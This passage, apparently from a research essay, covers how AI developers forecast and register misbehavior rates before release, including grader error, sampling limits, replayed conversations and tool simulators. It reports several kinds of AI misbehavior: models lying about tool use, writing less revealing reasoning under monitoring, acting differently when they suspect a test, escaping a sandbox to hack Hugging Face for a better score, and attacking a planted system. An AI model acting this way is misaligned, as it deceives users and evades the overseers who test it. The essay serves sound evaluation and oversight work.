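These false flags also make improvement look smaller than it is. If the true rate falls by half in the next model, from 10 to 5, the rate the grader reports will fall by only a quarter, from about 20 to about 15. OpenAI compares the problem of false flags to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

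A grader that misses 20% of misbehavior lowers the measured rate by about 20% of the true rate, whether the behavior is common or rare. False flags instead add a roughly fixed amount to the measured rate, which makes little difference when the behavior is common but can exceed the true rate when it is rare.

There is a standard correction for both errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of misbehaving responses that the grader flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. If θ is the true rate, the measured rate *p* is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

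*p* = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for AI graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases its recommended method on it. If the grader in the example caught only 80% of the misbehavior, it would flag 18 per 100,000, 8 correctly and 10 falsely. The correction subtracts the 10 false flags and divides the remaining 8 by 0.8, which recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

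The trouble is that nobody knows the grader's exact error rates. To estimate specificity, people have to check a sample of harmless responses and see how many the grader flagged. Suppose they check 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they should find one false flag on average, but they could easily find none or several. If the measured rate is 20 and the grader misses nothing, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on luck:

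| False flags found in 10,000 harmless responses | Chance of finding that many | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 20 |
| 1 | 37% | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −10 or lower |

To estimate the false-positive rate to within about 10%, the checkers would need to find around 100 false flags, which means reading about a million harmless responses. Reading just the flagged responses is much less work, since the grader flags only 20 in every 100,000. This shows how many flags are correct, but it doesn't find the cases that the grader missed.

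*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Such a grader flags harmless responses almost as often as bad ones, so its flags carry hardly any information.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one set of conversations it reported none. The study concludes that a rate near zero from such a grader gives no information about the true rate. It also calculates that if the grader had reported defects in 10% of cases, the true figure might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. It treats this range as only a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity per kind of defect, while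 the formula for correcting the reported rate needs sensitivity per response.

Developers can check a grader once and use the same correction for every later model only if the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that it may not. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false flags, possibly more for one model than for the other. On the hard-prompt test for hate, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 13.2%, up from 5.7%. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

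All of these methods treat human judgment as the truth, but mental health clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated whether ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations were acceptable. A category like emotional reliance may therefore have no exact true rate.

For these reasons, it seems best to forecast the grader's raw rate and score the forecast against the same grader's raw rate. Williams and colleagues did this and note that their rates come from fixed procedures that may be imperfect. A developer should publish any correction to the raw rate separately, since it helps readers judge how much misbehavior users actually face.

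### Categories that depend on the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and the graders for the honesty categories read it. Some categories are defined by what it contains. For example, a response counts as "has evaluation awareness" only if the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a test. If a later model suspects this but doesn't write it down, the measured rate will fall to zero.

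In a simulation based on public chat data, Williams and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from the graders to test how much it matters. For the honesty categories, the average forecast was off by a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So graders can apparently detect some of the misbehavior in these categories from the response alone. Williams and colleagues expect the effect of hiding the reasoning to differ by category.

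The assumption that models write down their intentions is already becoming less safe. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. In one test, telling the model that its reasoning was being monitored could make it write disproportionately less. If the measured rate of fabricated facts falls from one model to the next, the new model may be more honest, or it may reveal less in its reasoning. A developer should therefore mark in advance which forecasts depend on readable reasoning and measure separately whether the reasoning has become less informative.

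### What a sample can reveal

Chance alone makes rare behaviors hard to count. At GPT-5.4's harassment rate, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 440 cases, and random variation would typically change the count by about 5%. At its self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the same sample would contain only about 26 cases, and the count would typically vary by about 20%.

If a behavior never appears in the sample, the developer can still put an upper limit on its rate. When the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent responses is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

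(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − θ) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so θ = 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. If 700,000 responses contain no cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000.

Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can suggest far too high a frequency for a very rare side effect. The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. The same question applies to graders. If a grader catches only a fifth of the cases, the upper limit is five times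 as high, or about 2.1 per 100,000 in this example.

New kinds of misbehavior are even harder to count, because no grader exists for them yet. GPT-5.1 introduced one that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. To catch new kinds in GPT-5.4, they ran an automated audit that searched the conversations for unfamiliar behavior, and they registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur above a certain rate.

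They set that rate as follows. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there would be at most 10 new kinds. They wanted no more than a 5% chance that any sufficiently common kind would fall short of 10 appearances. Dividing the 5% equally among the 10 kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ* is then the lowest rate at which a behavior has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times in *N* responses:

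Pr[Binomial(*N*, θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

To be common enough, a behavior has to appear about 20 times on average, which leaves a 0.5% chance that it appears fewer than 10 times in a sample. At an average of 10, that chance is about 46%. With *N* at about 700,000, an average of 20 is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three is the same calculation for a single kind of behavior when one appearance is enough for the audit.

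As predicted, the audit found no new kind of misaligned behavior in GPT-5.4's conversations. But misbehavior at the threshold rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would still mean 28,600 cases in every billion responses. The calculation also treats responses as independent. If most cases of a new behavior come from a few users, a sample could miss it more easily than the formula implies.

The weakest part is the assumption that the audit never misses anything that appears 10 times. Finding 10 odd responses among 700,000 is difficult when nobody knows what to look for. The main evidence that the audit can do this is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But according to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find something near the threshold. Williams and colleagues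 acknowledge that this evidence is limited.

A test in the GPT-5.5 card gives a more direct reason for doubt, though it used a different monitor on coding tasks. OpenAI removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions to see how the monitor would rate that behavior if it were new. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. At the time, staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have overlooked many of the level-3 cases.

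### Why severe incidents resist rate forecasts

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million responses has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of one million. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Yet the failure would happen about 100 times in every billion responses.

The developer couldn't check a forecast for such a failure either. Suppose one forecaster predicts a rate of one in 10 million and another predicts one in 100 million. In a sample of 700,000, the chance of finding no failures is 93% under the first forecast and 99% under the second, so finding none would give the developer almost no reason to prefer one over the other. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling could help, but only with failures that those conversations can trigger.

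Minor misbehavior is common enough to count, but the evidence so far is mixed on whether it predicts severe misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at both low and high severity. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the increase was at low severity, and the level-3 rate was the same for both.

Severe failures may also happen in settings the forecast doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet while the company was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them score higher on the test. An OpenAI employee said that models under evaluation ran on a system the company didn't monitor by default (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of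 an AI Model*).

None of this was ChatGPT traffic, so even a perfect forecast for ChatGPT would have given no warning. A rate per response would also have described it poorly, because the thousands of actions the agents carried out over a weekend made up one incident.

OpenAI responded partly with a test for this failure. It gave models some of its hardest hacking problems and planted a vulnerable system nearby that they weren't supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55.4% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. Such a test can reveal a dangerous tendency that a million ordinary conversations would probably never trigger, but it can't show how often a similar situation will arise.

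## Producing the forecast

Once a developer has fixed its categories and graders, it needs to forecast a rate for each category before the model has any real users. The quickest method takes minutes, while the most laborious involves replaying hundreds of thousands of conversations. A developer that uses the laborious method should also produce the quick forecasts, because otherwise it can't tell whether the extra work was worthwhile.

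### Two cheap forecasts

For the previous-rate baseline, the developer counts the responses labeled as misbehavior, *K*, among *N* responses from the last model and predicts the same rate for the new one. Williams and colleagues predict (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) instead of *K*/*N*, a correction called Jeffreys smoothing, because their scoring rule gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinitely bad score if even one case turns up. With 200,000 responses, the correction turns a count of zero into a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

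Predicting that a new model will misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor is a hard baseline to beat, because successive models from one developer behave similarly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of the 20 categories. But this baseline can never predict an increase in misbehavior.

The other cheap forecast uses the hard-prompt tests that developers run anyway. Failure rates on those tests are far higher than real rates, but the two might still rise and fall together. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates:

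log *q* = α log *x* + β

Here *x* is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts, *q* is its failure rate in real use, and α and β are the numbers that make the line best fit past models. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as often on the hard prompts should misbehave twice as often in real use. To forecast GPT-5.4's rate in real use, the researchers put its failure rate on the hard prompts into the formula.

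They could fit each line to only three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A line has two unknowns, so three points barely constrain it. For help with violent crime, the three models failed 1.8%, 4.1% and 2.1% of the hard prompts, and their real rates were 35.2, 19.7 and 24.9 per 100,000. The best-fitting α for these numbers is about −0.6, so the formula predicts a lower real rate for a model that fails more of the hard prompts. That relationship is implausible and probably comes from chance or from changes in what users asked.

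The formula is also unreliable when a test score falls outside the range of past scores. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, whereas the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3%. The fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, all three earlier models had a test score of zero, so there was no trend to fit.

### Replaying real conversations

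Deployment simulation avoids the problem of converting test scores into real rates by testing the new model on what users actually ask. Suppose someone has spent several messages planning a trip with the current model and then asks whether a museum is open on Mondays. The developer deletes the current model's answer and has the unreleased model write one. If the new model says it checked the museum's website when it didn't, the grader counts a case of lying about tools. The full procedure has six steps:

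1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that could identify the user. Every message has the same chance of selection, so long conversations count for more, as they do in a rate per response.
2. **Cut.** Keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. **Answer.** Have the unreleased model write the next response, in a setup as close as possible to the live product.
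4. **Audit.** Run an automated search through the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
5. **Freeze.** Add any new kinds to the list of categories, then fix the grader's instructions for each one.
6. **Count.** Run the graders on the new responses. The share they label in each category is the forecast for that category.

The main advantage of replaying conversations is that nobody has to guess which prompts will make the model misbehave. One set of replayed conversations can be used for every category of misbehavior, while hard-prompt tests need a separate set of prompts for each. A developer can find rarer problems by replaying more conversations, which takes computing power but little human effort.

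The method simulates only one response per conversation. The earlier messages still contain the old model's replies, and the user never reacts to the new model's answer. If a new model were slightly more flattering, real users might confide in it more, and the conversation could develop in ways the simulation doesn't capture. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This is somewhat reassuring for most categories, but less so for slow-building ones such as reinforcing delusions.

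### Why a simulation can be wrong

A simulated rate can differ from the real one because the test environment doesn't match the product, or because users ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. A developer can separate these two errors after release by running the simulation again on users' conversations with the new model. This removes the error from changed requests, so any remaining error comes from the environment.

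Write *r*(new → old) for the rate when the new model answers conversations taken from the old one, *r*(new → new) for the rate when it answers conversations taken from its own deployment, and *r*(new) for its real rate. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

*r*(new → old) / *r*(new) = [*r*(new → old) / *r*(new → new)] × [*r*(new → new) / *r*(new)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed requests, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out, so if changed requests double the forecast and a poor environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect by luck and the developer will trust a flawed method. For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors.

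That is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can fix an environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search that a model runs during the simulation may return different results than it would have during the original conversation.

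A developer has less control over what users ask. Requests change with the seasons, the news and the product's tools. A change in privacy settings can also affect which conversations the developer is allowed to replay. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, seven weeks for GPT-5.2, which evens out seasonal swings. Because rates varied so much within a single model's deployment, they now think using only the latest conversations might have been better.

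No choice of period helps when the new model can do something that the old one couldn't. People don't ask a model to run their inbox until it can, so the old conversations contain no such requests to replay. Williams and colleagues say that their results, which all come from successive GPT-5 models, are not evidence that the method would survive a jump of that kind. (Outside researchers face a larger mismatch, since they have to replay public conversations instead of private ones.)

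### Simulating the tools of an agent

A faithful environment is much harder to build for agents. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands during a task, and what each one returns depends on files, servers and earlier commands. The developer usually can't recreate all of this as it was during the original task. It also can't safely let an unreleased model work on live systems, because the model might delete or leak something during the test.

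OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this *tool simulator* writes what the command would have returned. To test the approach, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last stage of each. GPT-5.4 served as the tool simulator, with four kinds of help:

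- **The original run.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. This also reproduces accidents such as a service being down, which matter because unexpected failures often lead a model to misbehave.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator has the project's files as they were at the time and can run commands that don't need a network.
- **Past examples.** It can search a database of commands and responses from other tasks to see what a given tool usually returns.
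- **Read-only access.** It can look things up on network services but can't change anything there.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared start of a task followed by two endings in random order, one from the real run and one from the simulation, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulation for the real run 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help improved realism on its own, and their effects seemed to add up. The researchers also had agents rewrite the instructions over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge more suspicious.

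This is a strong result, but a simulation that fools a judge can still give the wrong misbehavior rate, because the judge might overlook a flaw that changes how the agent behaves. A more capable judge might have noticed more. A more direct check is to have GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks and compare the resulting misbehavior rates with the real ones. OpenAI reports that the differences were "just about" within the margin of error.

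The simulator is probably least reliable when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs it. The simulator can copy real results as long as the new agent takes the same steps as the old one. But if the new agent does something else, such as attacking a server that the old agent never touched, the original run is much less useful and the simulator has to make up more of what happens.

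### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a forecast based on its behavior in tests will be too low. The size of the bias depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose suspicion stops all misbehavior, is equally likely in every simulated conversation, and never occurs in real ones. If the model suspects a test in 5% of simulated conversations, the forecast will be 95% of the real rate, and the difference hardly matters. If it suspects a test in all of them, the forecast will be zero whatever the real rate is.

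Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable their simulations were by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for traditional tests of mathematics, coding, scheming and cheating. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabeled often involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

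The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility while it works. It explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples in two groups of alignment tests. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

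However, these simulated conversations came from GPT-5.2 replaying its own deployment. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model wrote, and the mismatch in style could reveal that the conversation is simulated. This concern is realistic because Li and colleagues found that a replayed conversation keeps traces of its original model.

Later figures for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. OpenAI reports that when the model redid the 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs. Several models produced the original runs, so GPT-6 Astra's rate may be higher partly because it mentions tests more often everywhere, including in real use.

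OpenAI therefore puts more weight on the test in which a judge picks the real run. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time, so the simulation had detectable flaws. The drop from the earlier 49.5% doesn't prove that the simulator got worse, because the judge, the agent and the tasks were all different. The judge also sees both runs side by side, while an agent inside a simulation has nothing to compare it with.

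If GPT-6 Astra's suspicion were spread evenly over the tasks, it could lower the forecast by at most about 10%. But a model may suspect a test mainly when it sees an opportunity to misbehave. GPT-6 Astra received a severe flag on only 34 tasks but showed awareness of a test on about 5,200, so its suspicion could in principle have prevented many more severe actions than the monitor counted. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer over all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra did better, but this check is weak evidence of whether its absolute rate is right, and it misses suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

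Models recognizing that they are being tested is still much less of a problem in simulations than in tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

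The forecast can also be too high, because a model that believes it is in a harmless simulation may be more careless than it would be in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that during a simulated hacking task, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the task was simulated and often attacked targets outside it. The institute couldn't yet tell how much the first behavior influenced the second. It also noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so misbehavior that accompanies this belief may also occur outside tests.

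### Estimating failures too rare to count

Replaying a million conversations will probably not turn up a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Most methods for estimating such a rate without waiting for the failure to appear use the randomness in a model's answers. The same question can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time.

Checking only one answer per request can miss a lot of harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

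**Extrapolating from the riskiest queries.** *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict behavior at a larger scale. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, as the chance that the query produces the bad behavior. Even if the model hasn't misbehaved on any of 1,000 test queries, some have a higher *p* than others, and the highest values show how fast the risk grows as the number of queries increases.

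The method converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher *p* gives a higher score. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then solve for *Q* at a much larger *n* and convert that score back into a probability. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel type. They chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with other regularities in language models, so the choice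 has to be checked against the data.

Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase should also multiply it by two-thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of roughly 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 an exponent of about −1.8, or roughly 1 in 60. A developer could therefore predict that some users will get harmful answers fairly easily, even though no query in the test produced them that easily.

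Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models with generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 queries, this fell to 72%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

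Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same dangerous information. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, whereas real users may ask different questions, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it. The method mainly predicts the risk of the worst query, or the chance of at least one failure. To get a misbehavior rate, a developer would have to average *p* over all queries.

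**Biased sampling with correction.** Another approach, *importance sampling*, deliberately makes the failure common and then corrects the estimate for this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied it to inputs, searching for ones that made very small language models, with one to four layers, produce a chosen word. The true probability of that word was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

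Angell and colleagues apply it to the answers instead. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate for a query is the average over *k* answers:

*p* ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ [*P*real(answer) / *P*unsafe(answer)] × *h*(answer)

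Here *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of 1,000 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably need tens of thousands of answers to give a usable estimate.

The correction is exact on average, provided the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the real one can. In practice, the unsafe model must also resemble the real one. If it almost never writes a kind of answer that makes up much of the real model's harmful output, those answers will be missing from most samples and have enormous weights in the rest. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models, or by having the unsafe model write the beginning of an answer and the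 real one finish it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also found that the probability for one query is a poor guide to the probability for similar queries. Phi-4, another small model, had an estimated chance of 5 in a trillion of answering one request for ways to demean someone because of their gender. When another AI model reworded the request without trying to get around the safety training, the chance rose to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer therefore has to estimate the risk over a range of wordings.

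The method requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that don't reason before answering, and only on single questions. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations but haven't tested these extensions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, Wu and Hilton's search often finds no triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that nobody would have for a real model. Parulekar and Liu's own method, *splitting*, reaches a rare event in stages. If there are five stages, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passes it, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, though the researchers never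 had to observe anything rarer than one in ten. Like Wu and Hilton, they tested their method only on very small models.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the models' internals. But they generated the prompts by converting random numbers into words, and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how common such answers are in real use.

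The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a shortcut, which is to measure how often an altered version of the model fails at settings where failures are common, then extrapolate to the real model. This relies on an observed trend that may not hold elsewhere.

**Oversampling risky conversations.** To estimate a rate in real use, a developer would have to combine these ideas with replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations occurs only in those. Its rate among risky conversations is then 1 in 100,000. If the developer replays 500,000 risky conversations, it should see about five failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1%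 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. A million conversations chosen at random would most likely contain no failures.

The estimate depends on the filter. If some failures occur in conversations that the filter marks as safe, the developer will probably miss them. Finding just one among 500,000 replayed conversations marked as safe would raise the estimate to about 20 times the supposed rate. The correction also can't help with failures that no past conversation would trigger. Until someone tests such a method against real outcomes, a developer should publish its estimates of rare failures separately from its ordinary forecasts, because the rare-failure estimates could have far larger errors.

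### Turning a forecast into a range

Williams and colleagues registered a single number for each category. A reader who sees only 36.5 per 100,000 can't tell whether an outcome of 63.4 would be surprising. A range would show this, but the obvious way to calculate one makes it much too narrow.

Suppose the 36.5 came from 73 cases in 200,000 replayed responses. A count of that size typically varies by about 12% by chance, which gives a 95% range of roughly 28 to 45. That range would be right if sample size were the only source of error. But the larger errors come from the environment and from changes in what users ask, and they can't be calculated from the count.

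Past errors include them. Before GPT-5.4, the researchers could compare the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The published rates give the following ratios of outcome to forecast for nine categories. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Extremism | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Violence | 1.1 | 2.0 |
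| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 |

The 18 ratios, sorted from lowest to highest, divide the number line into 19 gaps. If the next ratio is equally likely to fall into any gap, it has a 15 in 19 chance, or 79%, of landing between the second-lowest ratio (0.62) and the second-highest (3.85). Multiplying the forecast by these two ratios gives its range. For harassment, the range is 22 to 140 per 100,000, and the outcome of 63.4 is well inside it. The outcomes for the other eight categories also fall within their ranges.

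The range is wide, and it isn't centered on the forecast, because 12 of the 18 past forecasts were too low. It is safer to show this skew in the range than to correct for it by raising new forecasts, because two past errors per category are too few to separate a consistent bias from luck. Raising the forecast would have worked very well for harassment, where multiplying the forecast of 36.5 by the average past ratio gives 68. For violent wrongdoing, the same correction would have changed a forecast of 15.9, which was exactly right, to 43.

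The 79% is probably too high. The 18 errors come from only two releases, and a flaw in the simulation of one release can push the errors in many categories in the same direction. The researchers also calculated these forecasts after the outcomes existed. A developer will get better ranges as it collects errors from more releases, but each major change to the simulation makes the older errors less relevant.

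Past forecast errors for one kind of misbehavior may also be a poor guide to the errors for another. Calculator hacking depends much more on tools than any of the nine categories do, and its rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast, far outside any range based on the table. A developer should calculate ranges separately for categories that involve tools. If it has no past errors for such a category, it should say so instead of using a range from elsewhere.

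## Registering the forecast and letting outsiders check it

Outsiders can hold a developer to a forecast only if they can see when the developer made it and which count of misbehavior they should check it against. The date is easy to establish, but the count is harder because the developer can decide any unspecified step of the counting after seeing the results.

### What a registration has to contain

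The registration has to name the exact model version, system prompt and reasoning setting, because developers keep changing models after release. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

The registration should include each grader's full instructions and the exact model that runs them. The developer should keep that model available for years, since nobody can repeat a count without it. The simpler forecasts should include raw counts as well as rates. With the counts on record, someone might have noticed sooner that OpenAI's researchers had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts.

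A developer has to be free to fix a misbehaving model after release, so a registration can't rule out changes, but it can include rules for scoring the forecast when one happens. A new filter makes little difference if the forecast covers what the model writes before any filter acts. A new system prompt can make a large difference, so a sensible rule is to score the affected categories on conversations from before the change and publish the rate after it separately. If developers could drop those categories instead, they could easily avoid being scored on any forecast that was going badly.

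If the developer cancels the release, it should still publish the forecast, even though there will be no outcome to score. Otherwise the record will omit forecasts that looked bad enough to stop a release, and readers will get too favorable a picture of the developer's unreleased models. If the developer retrains the model because of a worrying forecast, the retrained model needs a new forecast, and the old one should stay on the record with a note explaining why it was replaced.

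Here is a shortened registration for an invented Model B, which is to replace Model A:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | February 19, 2027 |
| Model | Model B, version of February 10, default reasoning setting, system prompt attached |
| Categories | Harassment; lying about tools (definitions attached) |
| Grader | Model G, version of January 5, instructions attached; labels the last response only |
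| Traffic | Consumer chat from users who allow use of their data; no temporary chats, business accounts or attachments; responses as written, before filters |
| Window and sample | Days 7 to 21 after full release; 700,000 responses chosen at random |
| Forecast per 100,000 | Harassment: 45 (80% range: 25 to 130). Lying about tools: 180 (no range, for lack of past errors in tool categories) |
| Simpler forecast | Model A's rates: harassment 63 (126 of 200,000); lying about tools 210 (420 of 200,000) |
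| Scoring rule | Average negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the counts are under each forecast; formula attached |
| Changes after release | A new system prompt or model version ends the scored period for the categories it affects; later rates appear separately, with a dated log of changes |
| Outcome data | 1% of users get Model B from February 22; the forecasters can't see those conversations or any counts from them until the results are final |
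| Assumptions | Users will ask Model B for much the same things as Model A; the replay software works like the live product; the grader makes the same mistakes on replayed and real responses (evidence attached) |
| Results | Due 60 days after the window closes, whatever they are |
| If cancelled | This registration becomes public within 60 days, with the reason |

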